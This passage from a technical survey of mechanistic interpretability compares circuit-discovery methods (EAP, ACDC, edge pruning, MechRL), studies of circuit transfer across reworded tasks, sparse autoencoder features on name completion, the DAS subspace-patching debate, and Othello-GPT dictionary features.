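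A simpler method, which averages the gradients at just the clean and corrupted inputs, matched EAP-IG on every task except verb agreement. In the min(a, 1) example, the simpler method also gives −1, but only because the bend lies halfway between the two activations. If the clean activation were 4, the true effect would still be −1, but the two-point estimate would be (0 − 4) × ½ = −2.

These experiments also cast doubt on earlier comparisons based on overlap with manual circuits. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the manual greater-than circuit was 51% faithful. The equivalent circuit for name completion was 0% faithful. A circuit can contain nearly all the right nodes and still lack an essential connection, so overlap with a published circuit is weak evidence that a search method works.

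### Learning a mask

ACDC decides on edges in sequence, and EAP scores each one separately. Edge pruning chooses them jointly by training. Each edge e gets a mask value mₑ between 0 and 1, which blends its clean and corrupted activations:

activation on edge e = mₑ × clean + (1 − mₑ) × corrupted

The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce an objective such as:

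KL divergence from the full model + λ × Σ mₑ

The first term encourages faithfulness, and the second adds a penalty of λ for each edge, so raising λ gives a smaller circuit. At the end, rounding each mask value to 0 or 1 gives a definite set of edges.

Conmy and colleagues tested an earlier version of this idea, Subnetwork Probing, which learns masks for components instead of edges. On greater-than, its area under the curve was 0.806 with KL divergence, a little below ACDC's 0.853. With the probability difference it scored 0.812, so the choice of measure affected it much less than it affected ACDC. It still found only one input to an OR gate, as the penalty on size favors dropping a redundant component.

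### One policy for many behaviours

Khadka (2026) points out in *MechRL* that these methods, including the edge pruning that Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, start from scratch for each behaviour. MechRL instead uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to produce a single pruning policy that can work on several behaviours.

For each behaviour, EAP-IG first reduces the roughly 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small to the 3,000 with the highest scores. The policy then makes a series of cuts. At each step it can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all the remaining edges out of one component, or stop. After each cut, one run of the model measures the new faithfulness f, which is 1 minus the KL divergence divided by its value with every edge cut. The reward is the change in:

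Φ = w(1 − k/3,000) − λ max(0, target − f)

Here k is the number of edges left, and w and λ are fixed weights. While f stays above the target, removing 30 edges adds 0.01w to the score. Below the target, the second term heavily penalises any further loss of faithfulness. Each behaviour has its own target, set slightly below the faithfulness of its 3,000 candidate edges.

Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours and reports that it found a faithful circuit for each. The behaviours covered three kinds of mechanism, with four variants each of name completion, greater-than and the Python documentation task. He then froze the policy and applied it to seven new behaviours, including verb agreement, acronyms and simple syllogisms. The circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges. Random circuits of the same size had no faithfulness, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

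For the six behaviours with published components to compare, the circuits included 42 of the 44 components. Hundreds of edges can touch a large share of the model's 156 heads and MLP layers, so this overlap is less impressive than it sounds. Brief extra training on each new behaviour reduced the circuits to between 290 and 700 edges, with faithfulness between 0.892 and 0.995. On one syllogism task, the circuit shrank from 1,175 edges to 290 while its faithfulness rose from 0.826 to 0.920.

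Khadka acknowledges that a separate search for each behaviour still finds smaller circuits with less computation than the policy does. MechRL also relies on EAP-IG to choose the candidate edges, so it can't recover an edge that EAP-IG ranked too low.

### Methods in current toolkits

CircuitKIT, the toolkit from Seth and colleagues, offers thirteen search methods. It labels six as stable, meaning that its developers have tested them on the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen model families:

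| Method | How it chooses components or edges | Needs corrupted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | Gradient at the clean input | Yes |
| EAP-IG | Gradients averaged along a straight line | Yes |
| EAP-GP | Gradients averaged along a path adapted to the model | Yes |
| ACDC | Removes edges one at a time | Yes |
| IBCircuit | Learns a mask by gradient descent | No |
| CD-T | Splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows both forward | No |

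EAP-IG is the recommended default. The other seven methods are further variants of attribution patching, including the two-point average, and the developers have validated them only on name completion in GPT-2. The list includes neither MechRL nor the edge pruning method of Bhaskar and colleagues. Seth and colleagues count two methods each in Auto-Circuit (an older toolkit) and MIB (a benchmark for comparing search methods).

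The last column of the table matters to anyone studying a new behaviour. Seth and colleagues think the need to write matched clean and corrupted prompts is the main practical obstacle to circuit search and has largely confined it to a few standard tasks.

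## Circuits found on reworded versions of one task

In an automated search, only the prompts define the task. EAP-IG scores every edge on each prompt, averages the scores and returns one circuit. This method assumes that the model handles all the prompts in the same way, and it would still return one circuit if the model handled half of them differently.

### One circuit for two tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by mixing two unrelated tasks. One was addition ("10 + 50 ="). The other listed a few objects with the box that held each one, such as a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and asked what one of the boxes contained. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, and kept the top 5% of edges each time. Faithfulness is 0 for the corrupted result and 1 for the full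 model's:

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is mostly the two single-task circuits combined. Of its edges, 28% are in both of those circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the box circuit and 2% are in neither. You can't tell from its faithfulness that it covers two mechanisms. Mixing the tasks doesn't always produce a combined circuit. With plain EAP, the same mixture gave a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on boxes, so that circuit worked mainly for addition.

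### Rewording the name-completion task

Rai and colleagues then asked whether a model can also use several mechanisms for a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: seven of name completion, 17 of the box task, five of addition and three of continuing a repeated sequence. Each variant keeps the rule that determines the answer but changes the complexity, sentence structure or vocabulary. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 others to test it. They did this in GPT-2 small, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wherever the model could do the task.

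The standard name-completion prompts mix both orders of "Mary" and "John". The table shows how circuits of about 1,600 edges in GPT-2 small scored on these prompts and on the six other variants:

| Test prompts | Variant's own circuit | Circuit from standard prompts | Circuit from "John"-first prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| "Mary" always first | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
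| "John" always first | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Passive ("John was given a drink by") | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Three people | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| "Person X" and "Person Y" as names | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

The circuit from standard prompts loses much of its faithfulness on some variants. However, the last column shows that the circuit from "John"-first prompts scores higher than the variant's own circuit on standard, passive, three-person and extra-sentence prompts. All the circuits are the same size, so EAP-IG must have missed a better circuit for those prompts, and some of the differences between circuits come from the search rather than the model. GPT-2 small also gets only 61% of the three-person prompts and 68% of the extra-sentence prompts right, so low scores on those prompts may partly reflect their difficulty.

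Rai and colleagues count a transfer as a failure if a circuit found on one variant scores lower on another variant than that variant's own circuit does, by more than a noise margin estimated by resampling the test prompts. They compared 136 pairs of variants across all tasks and models. Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in one direction in 86 and in neither in seven. Rai and colleagues treat only failure in both directions as strong evidence of separate mechanisms, since a one-way failure could mean that one mechanism includes the other.

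In GPT-2 small, only the pair with names and letters failed in both directions, losing 27 points in one and 13 in the other. The same pair failed in both directions in Llama and Qwen. It also lost 28 and 29 points in GPT-2 small when each edge was patched directly, so the gradient estimate doesn't explain the failure. However, the letter prompts change more than the names, because they also put "Person" before every letter, including the answer.

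Other results depend more on the search method. With direct patching, the standard and extra-sentence circuits transferred well in both directions, while the passive and "Mary"-first circuits lost 26 and 42 points on each other's prompts. Some of the seven two-way failures are also narrow. In Qwen, a circuit for questions about the eighth box scored 92% on questions about the fourth, while that variant's own circuit scored 98%. The gap of about 6 points is only slightly larger than the 5.3-point margin, which accounts for variation in the test prompts but not for how much the circuit would change if the search ran again on new prompts.

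### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts first and then finding a circuit for each group. Their version works as follows:

1. Compute EAP-IG scores for every edge on each prompt, without averaging across prompts.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress each prompt's list of marked edges into 20 numbers, and use a clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar numbers.
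4. Run the ordinary search on each group.

On a mixture of name completion and repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, this produced seven groups, none of which contained both tasks. It also worked fairly well on the seven pairs that had failed in both directions. At least 87% of the prompts were in a group made up mostly of one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. Different groups' circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups.

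For the remaining pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. In the single-task experiments, Rai and colleagues also fixed the number of groups in advance, because choosing it automatically produced too many. A researcher with a new dataset wouldn't know the right number, and would still have to work out what the prompts in each group have in common.

### Different circuits, same computation

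In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a team at the Technical University of Darmstadt changed the words in the prompts but not their structure. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model must predict the target. The team drew the words from four bands, grouped by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on fresh samples, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

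The circuits showed some signs of specialising by word frequency, but the search that found them was unstable. In the largest model, circuits for the rarest words kept 3.2% of the edges and those for the most common words kept 2.5%. Overlap, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit, averaged 0.385 between circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. Repeated searches on the same band therefore found quite different circuits. Of the edges unique to one condition, 87–93% appeared in only one of its three runs.

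To test what those edges do, the team added the edges unique to one condition to the edges shared by all five. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 in that condition and by 0.733 in the others. The extra edges help the model copy words but are hardly specific to rare or common ones. The team also swapped residual-stream activations at the final position between prompts from different bands. In every model except the smallest, the output followed the donor prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as it did for swaps within a band. The team calls this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization".

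This negative result is convincing only if the tests can detect real specialisation, so the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model must either copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. In those models, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. These models are far simpler than a pretrained one, where two mechanisms may be harder to separate.

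A smaller study of verb agreement gave similar results. Edges unique to one frequency band helped on the other bands 94–99% as much as on that band, and the advantage for the band used in the search was statistically significant in only one of the five models.

### Where the two papers disagree

Both papers conclude that a faithful circuit need not be the model's only mechanism for a task, and both test circuits on conditions not used to find them. They differ on what low overlap shows. Rai and colleagues cite it as supporting evidence, because pairs that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45, compared with about 0.55 for the other pairs. The Darmstadt team found lower overlaps between circuits that did the same job. One of Rai and colleagues' results supports the Darmstadt view. The circuit for "10 + 50 =" scored 1.00 on "What is the addition of 20 and 40?", slightly above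 that variant's own circuit, although the two circuits overlapped by only 0.35.

Transfer failures also need careful interpretation, because transfer can fail for reasons other than a different mechanism. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common ones, but circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Rai and colleagues would probably count a drop of that size as a one-way failure. The Darmstadt team attributes it to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, not to a different mechanism. Circuit size can't explain Rai and colleagues' 86 one-way failures, since they held it fixed.

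The findings are compatible, because a model may copy rare and common words in the same way but handle "Mary" and "Person X" differently. Swapping activations between name and letter prompts would test this more directly than comparing edges. Circuits that share components may still compute different things. The Darmstadt team cites work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which the same name mover head carries different internal signals depending on the prompt template.

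### Whole components or single edges

The Darmstadt team argues that the usual way of scoring circuits, a source-level test, hides this redundancy. This test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, while an edge-level test keeps only the edges that the search selected. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions gave 12% accuracy in the edge-level test and 85 percentage points more in the source-level test. The common edges therefore look like a nearly complete circuit at source level, but the edge-level test shows a large gap in accuracy. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions close 99% of that gap in every model except the smallest.

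Edge-level scores aren't always lower, however. Miller and colleagues got scores above 100% by ablating edges. This is possible because they measured the logit difference, which has no upper limit, so removing connections that oppose the answer can push a circuit's score past the full model's. The Darmstadt team measured accuracy, which can't exceed 100%. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the unit ablated and the metric.

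The type of ablation also matters, as Miller and colleagues showed with their small compiled transformer. With resampling, edges unique to one condition gave that condition a small but statistically significant accuracy advantage of 0.016–0.029. With mean ablation, the advantage was not significant in any model. This is limited support for a single mechanism, because in the largest model under mean ablation, the edges raised accuracy by 0.141 in their own condition and 0.093 in the others, starting from a set of common edges that barely worked.

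### More than one valid explanation

Stricter tests can rule out a circuit, but passing them doesn't show that a circuit is unique. According to the Darmstadt team, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that many published circuits don't pass strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

In all models except the smallest, each of the team's own circuits kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on the condition used to find it, and removing any of the 75 circuits left accuracy at 0.44% or less. Yet in those larger models, 52–79% of the edges were missing from at least one other circuit that performed equally well. Such an edge may still matter within the circuit that contains it, but another circuit can evidently do the task without it.

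Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They trained MLPs on Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs and give a true-or-false output. They then either found a circuit and interpreted it, or proposed an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Both strategies gave many valid answers. Several circuits reproduced the function without error, a single circuit could support several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network under causal tests. The number of valid explanations increased greatly with the size of the network.

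For example, there are two ways to write XOR, which is true when exactly one of A and B is true:

- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

The formulas have different intermediate steps, but Méloux and colleagues found that intervening on those steps can still leave several explanations consistent with the results.

One response is to report what many valid circuits share. The Darmstadt team recommends running at least three searches, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that appear in most of the resulting circuits. This takes a lot of compute, since the team's 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours. It also doesn't explain why the circuits differ. The search may be unstable, or the model may contain several independent routes to the answer, and the team's evidence can't rule out either. Components may also be the wrong units, and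 circuits made of features might vary less, but the team didn't test this.

A more modest response is to claim only that a circuit is sufficient for a particular set of prompts, and then measure how far it generalises.

### Random edges and transfer tests in an animacy study

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, take this approach to study how models choose between animate and inanimate nouns. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" should be followed by something inanimate, such as "storm". They scored each prompt by the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns. They kept only the 45–50% of prompt pairs on which the model favoured the right kind of noun for both prompts, so the circuits don't explain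 the model's mistakes.

EAP-IG found circuits with 85% faithfulness in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. Qwen needed 1.74% of its edges and the others 7–13%. Punzo and colleagues then ran several checks:

- Random circuits of the same size scored 86–94 percentage points lower in faithfulness.
- Searches on three different samples gave circuits with overlaps of 0.8–1.0.
- Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges cut faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, while removing other groups of 20 did much less damage.
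- After they removed the circuit and searched again, they found no strong backup.

The comparison with random edges is the easiest of these tests to pass. Each of the Darmstadt team's circuits also beat 100 random ones, even though they differed from one another. The 20-edge result is more informative, but those edges may not be specific to animacy. One of the highest-ranked edges runs from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, and EAP's circuits for verb agreement failed partly because they lacked that edge.

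The transfer tests show more clearly what the circuits cover. Punzo and colleagues tested them on sentences from another dataset, such as "Amanda was respected by some", on the original sentences with names as answers, and on both changes together. The table gives each circuit's accuracy, with the full model's in brackets:

| Model | New sentences | Names as answers | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
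| GPT-2 small | 95% (85%) | 69% (100%) | 5% (86%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% (92%) | 83% (100%) | 47% (84%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% (89%) | 89% (100%) | 17% (94%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% (84%) | 79% (100%) | 52% (94%) |

Most of the circuits still work after one change but not after both. The full models still do well in the last column, so they must be using connections that the circuits lack. Faithfulness scores alone would not have revealed this failure. Punzo and colleagues report that each model's circuit had the same faithfulness in the first and last tests, between 0.86 and 0.92 depending on the model, although the accuracy of GPT-2 small's circuit fell from 95% to 5%.

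## Dictionary features on the name-completion task

The S-inhibition heads in the name-completion circuit pass on both the repeated name and its location, so patching a whole head changes both. Researchers have tried to separate these signals by patching single directions in activation space. The task is a convenient test because they already know roughly what the directions should represent.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

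Suppose two neurons store two features in this way:

n₁ = f₁ + f₂ and n₂ = f₁ − f₂

It follows that f₁ = (n₁ + n₂)/2 and f₂ = (n₁ − n₂)/2. The table shows what happens when two prompts differ only in f₁ and a researcher patches from the second into the first:

| Run | n₁, n₂ | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second prompt | 3, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| First prompt, n₁ patched | 3, −1 | 1 | 2 |
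| First prompt, patched along the direction (1, 1) | 3, 1 | 2 | 1 |

Patching the neuron moves f₁ only halfway and gives f₂ a value it had in neither prompt. Patching along (1, 1), which changes both neurons by the same amount, changes only f₁. Patching both neurons in full would also work here, but if the prompts differed in f₂, it would change f₂ too.

The two feature directions in this example are at right angles, and with only two neurons there can't be a third direction at right angles to both. In 2022, Elhage and other researchers proposed that networks get around this limit through superposition, representing more features than a layer has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles. Each active feature then interferes slightly with the others, which a network can tolerate if the features are sparse, meaning that each is active on only a few inputs.

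If that is right, a few directions from a large dictionary should be enough to rebuild any given activation. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn such a dictionary from recorded activations, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version:

- Encoder: c = ReLU(Mx + b)
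- Decoder: x̂ = Mᵀc = Σ cᵢfᵢ
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ |cᵢ|

Here x is the activation and x̂ its reconstruction. Each row of M is a dictionary feature fᵢ, and the coefficient cᵢ is how active that feature is. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors, and the second is the sparsity penalty, whose strength is α. The rows of M have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the sparsity penalty by making the features longer and the coefficients smaller. Many later versions use separate encoder and decoder matrices, as in the general form in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026).

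The two-neuron example shows why the penalty helps. When f₁ is 2 and f₂ is 0, both neurons have the value 2. A dictionary made of the two neurons needs two coefficients of 2, for a penalty of 4α. A dictionary that contains the direction (1, 1), scaled to length 1, needs one coefficient of about 2.83, for a penalty of about 2.83α. If the features are usually active one at a time, the second dictionary has a lower loss.

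The reconstruction is approximate. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

### Fewer patches than principal components

Cunningham and colleagues tested their dictionaries on name completion in Pythia-410M, a model with 24 layers. They ran the model on a base sentence such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and on a target sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". They then patched selected features in the residual stream at layer 11:

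x′ = x + Σ (c̄ᵢ − cᵢ)fᵢ, summed over the selected features

Here cᵢ is the feature's activation on the base sentence and c̄ᵢ its activation on the target sentence. The formula changes only the selected features, so it leaves the error term in place. They measured the KL divergence between the model's output with the patch and its unpatched output on the target sentence. To decide which features to patch first, they ran ACDC, treating each feature as an independent contribution to the output.

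To reach a given KL divergence, the sparse dictionaries needed fewer patches and smaller edits than principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage over PCA. The result is a set of curves, so no single count of features summarizes the difference. A stronger sparsity penalty made reconstruction worse, so some of the difference between the two sentences remained even after many patches.

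The dictionaries were trained on general text, so the advantage didn't come from fitting them to this task. But the test covers one layer at a time and doesn't trace how features in different layers affect one another. PCA is also a fairly easy baseline to beat, because it can only find perpendicular directions, and superposition implies that the right directions aren't all perpendicular.

### Finding heads from discrete codes

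O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, used autoencoders for a different purpose. They kept attention heads as the nodes and used learned features to decide which heads belong in the circuit. Their positive examples are prompts with a right answer, such as "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to". In the matching negative examples, a third person, Andrej, gives the model. The method works as follows:

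1. Record every head's output on each prompt, averaged over token positions.
2. Train one small autoencoder on the outputs from ten prompts, half of them positive.
3. Give each head a code on each prompt, which is the number of its most active feature.
4. For each head, count the codes that appear only on positive prompts and divide by the number of different codes that appear on any prompt.
5. Normalise these scores across heads and keep the heads above a threshold.

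Suppose a head has codes 4, 17 and 52 on positive prompts and codes 4 and 9 on negative ones. Two of its four codes appear only on positive prompts, so its score is 0.5. A second version counts pairs of codes that occur together in two heads. O'Neill and Bui call this edge-level identification, although its last step still scores heads.

They tested the method on name completion, greater-than and the Python documentation task, and compared its results with manual circuits by area under the curve. It beat ACDC at both levels on all three tasks, except at edge level on the documentation task, where ACDC did better. The whole process typically took less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small, while ACDC takes several hours on name completion.

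O'Neill and Bui also ran the circuits with activations from corrupted prompts in all the other heads:

| Circuit in GPT-2 small | Name completion: heads | Logit difference | Greater-than: heads | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 144 | 3.55 | 144 | 0.770 |
| Manual circuit | 26 | 4.11 | 9 | 0.713 |
| Circuit from codes | 40 | 3.62 | 29 | 0.765 |
| Random heads outside the circuit from codes | 40 | −2.23 | 29 | −0.379 |

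The circuits from codes come close to the full model's scores, but they are much larger than the manual ones. The name-completion circuit includes both negative name movers, which ACDC tends to miss. That is an advantage, though a circuit with 40 of the model's 144 heads is more likely to include any given head than a smaller circuit is. O'Neill and Bui also picked the threshold whose circuit best matched the manual one, which a researcher studying a new behaviour couldn't do.

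The method is fast because it finds heads without any interventions, but this is also its main weakness. A code that appears only on positive prompts shows that the head's output differs between the two kinds of prompt, but the difference may not affect the answer. On the greater-than task, for instance, the method selected several heads in layers 10 and 11, although Hanna and colleagues had attributed the computation to MLP layers. O'Neill and Bui suggest that these heads may only appear to perform the computation because the method ignores MLP layers. They also concede that the codes may be hard to interpret. The autoencoder has 200 features for outputs with 768 dimensions, so it compresses the outputs and does not provide the large dictionary needed to handle superposition.

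### A comparison with supervised features

None of these tests shows how close learned features come to the best available ones. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, addressed this by building a reference dictionary from labelled prompts. They described each name-completion prompt by three attributes: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which of the two comes first. The feature for a value such as "the subject is John" is the average activation over all prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts. An activation in GPT-2 small is then approximately:

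average + feature for "Mary" + feature for "John" + feature for the order

To change the subject from John to Paul, they subtracted the John feature and added the Paul feature. They then checked whether the model predicted the same token as it did when the whole activation was replaced with one from a prompt that had the new value. With the supervised edits, the predictions matched more than 80% of the time in every part of the circuit they tested, so simple directions for these attributes exist.

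They then trained sparse autoencoders at every location in the circuit, some on name-completion prompts and others on general web text. In this test, a search algorithm chose which learned features to remove and add for each prompt, so a dictionary could succeed even if its features didn't match the three attributes or make sense to a person.

The task-specific autoencoders could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but they needed more feature changes than the supervised dictionary did. The autoencoders trained on web text often needed 32 or more feature changes to have a statistically significant effect. As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained task-specific autoencoders whose dictionary directions stayed fixed at random values. At editing, these did much worse than the ordinary task-specific autoencoders but about as well as those trained on web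 text.

The features did better on interpretability. Makelov and colleagues matched each feature to a description such as "the subject is John" and scored how well the description predicted when the feature was active. Many features in both kinds of autoencoder scored well and agreed with the known roles of the heads. In the task-specific autoencoders, keeping only the well-described features often preserved much of the model's performance. A feature can therefore be easy to describe but work poorly for changing what it describes.

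Two problems appeared in the input that determines where name mover 10.0 attends:

- **Feature occlusion.** This input carries both names, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The autoencoders learned many features for indirect objects but few for subjects. The supervised features for indirect objects are slightly larger, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank them in the activations, more subject features appeared.
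- **Over-splitting.** The order of the names has only two values, but the autoencoders often used ten or more features for it. Each was active on a small group of prompts with nothing obvious in common.

More data won't necessarily fix over-splitting. In a toy model with two clusters of activations, Makelov and colleagues showed that an autoencoder with many features can have a lower loss than an ideal one with two, even with unlimited data. The training objective can therefore favour the less interpretable dictionary.

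These results don't contradict those of Cunningham and colleagues, who showed that sparse features beat PCA in another model, not that they were the best possible. Makelov and colleagues didn't tune their autoencoders exhaustively and tested only one task on one model. Their comparison also assumes that their three attributes are the right ones to control, but the model could use others that a dictionary captures better.

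### How patching a direction can mislead

A researcher can search for a single direction that controls the answer instead of learning a whole dictionary. Geiger and colleagues introduced one method for this, distributed alignment search (DAS), in 2023. It uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that the usual score for such searches assumes that activations for different variables don't overlap, which may not hold in real networks.

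Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a further problem. A patch along a direction can succeed even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. They illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, since it is always 0. Only h₃ carries the signal. Now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1:

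1. The hidden activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), so they differ by (4, 0, 4).
2. The part of this difference that lies along the direction is (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The patch changes the output from 1 to 5 because the variation in h₁ switches on h₂, which is never active in a normal run. The direction therefore only appears to store the input.

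MLP layers have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the order of the names in MLP layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the circuit. They also searched the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how far each patch lowered the logit difference, where 100% removes the model's preference for the right name, and how often the model switched to the other name:

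| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Switched names |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a part that can't influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly helps the right answer. The residual stream direction keeps its effect in both checks. Every direction in the residual stream can affect later computation, so for the first check Makelov and colleagues removed the part that has no effect on the three name movers' queries. They also found an MLP direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers,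 which suggests that a successful patch is weak evidence of what the layer learned.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary along directions that don't affect the next layer, and they see no reason why a faithful direction must avoid them. They argue that even h₃, the unit that carries the signal in the toy network, fails the test. The part of the h₃ direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which loses 80% of the effect.

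That figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, and the patch then gives 5, the full effect, although Wu and colleagues predict an even larger loss in a footnote. But the rescaled test gives 5 for the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) too. With only one output, the weights respond to only one direction, so the two patches become identical. The toy network therefore can't show that the test works. This limitation doesn't carry over directly to GPT-2's MLP layers, whose output has 768 dimensions.

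Wu and colleagues' argument about measurement is stronger. If a direction switches the name only 4.2% of the time, they consider that a failure to find anything rather than an illusion. A large percentage fall in the logit difference can also leave behaviour unchanged. If the right name has a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the difference falls by about half but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure because several components often share a signal, so three components that each shift the logit difference by half could together change the answer.

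Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found similar directions for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Each direction came from a single pair of facts, so it may not work for any others. This objection doesn't apply to the name-completion result, which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates.

The two groups agree on where the order of the names is represented. Wu and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, which switched the answer 70% of the time, compared with 4% for the MLP layer. No individual head in layer 8 worked alone. Leaving out 8.6 or 8.10, both S-inhibition heads, reduced the effect most, but those two together switched the answer less than 20% of the time. The signal therefore seems to be spread over more heads than the manual circuit includes.

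A researcher who judged the MLP direction only by its 46.7% score would probably add that layer to the circuit. Patching the whole layer as well would reveal the mistake. Sparse autoencoders are less prone to this problem because they are trained to reconstruct activations, not to affect the answer. But a feature learned from MLP neurons can still have a disconnected part, so patches along it need the same check.

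## Tracing dictionary features without patching in Othello-GPT

Patching features one at a time takes a separate run for each, and a dictionary can contain thousands. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates how much each feature contributes to later ones, using the model's weights and its activations from a single normal run. The paper applies this method to Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on the board game Othello.

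### The game and its features

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc flips any straight line of the opponent's discs that lies between it and another of the player's own discs. Othello-GPT is trained only on lists of moves and learns to predict legal next moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced the model and showed that a non-linear probe could still read the board state from the model's activations. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe is enough if it labels each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of "black", "white" or "empty". The players alternate, so a disc that is "mine" at one move is "yours" at the next.

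He and colleagues trained a smaller version with six layers, a 128-dimensional residual stream and 1.2 million parameters. They then trained a dictionary of 1,024 features on the output of each attention and MLP layer. To interpret a feature, they looked at the 2,048 board states that activated it most. The features follow the order of the computation:

- In layer 0, many features represent the current move, such as "the move is at g-3".
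- In layers 1 to 4, many represent the board, such as "f-1 holds an opponent's disc".
- In layer 5, many attention features represent empty squares, and many MLP features represent legal moves. A feature for a legal move raises the logit of that move.

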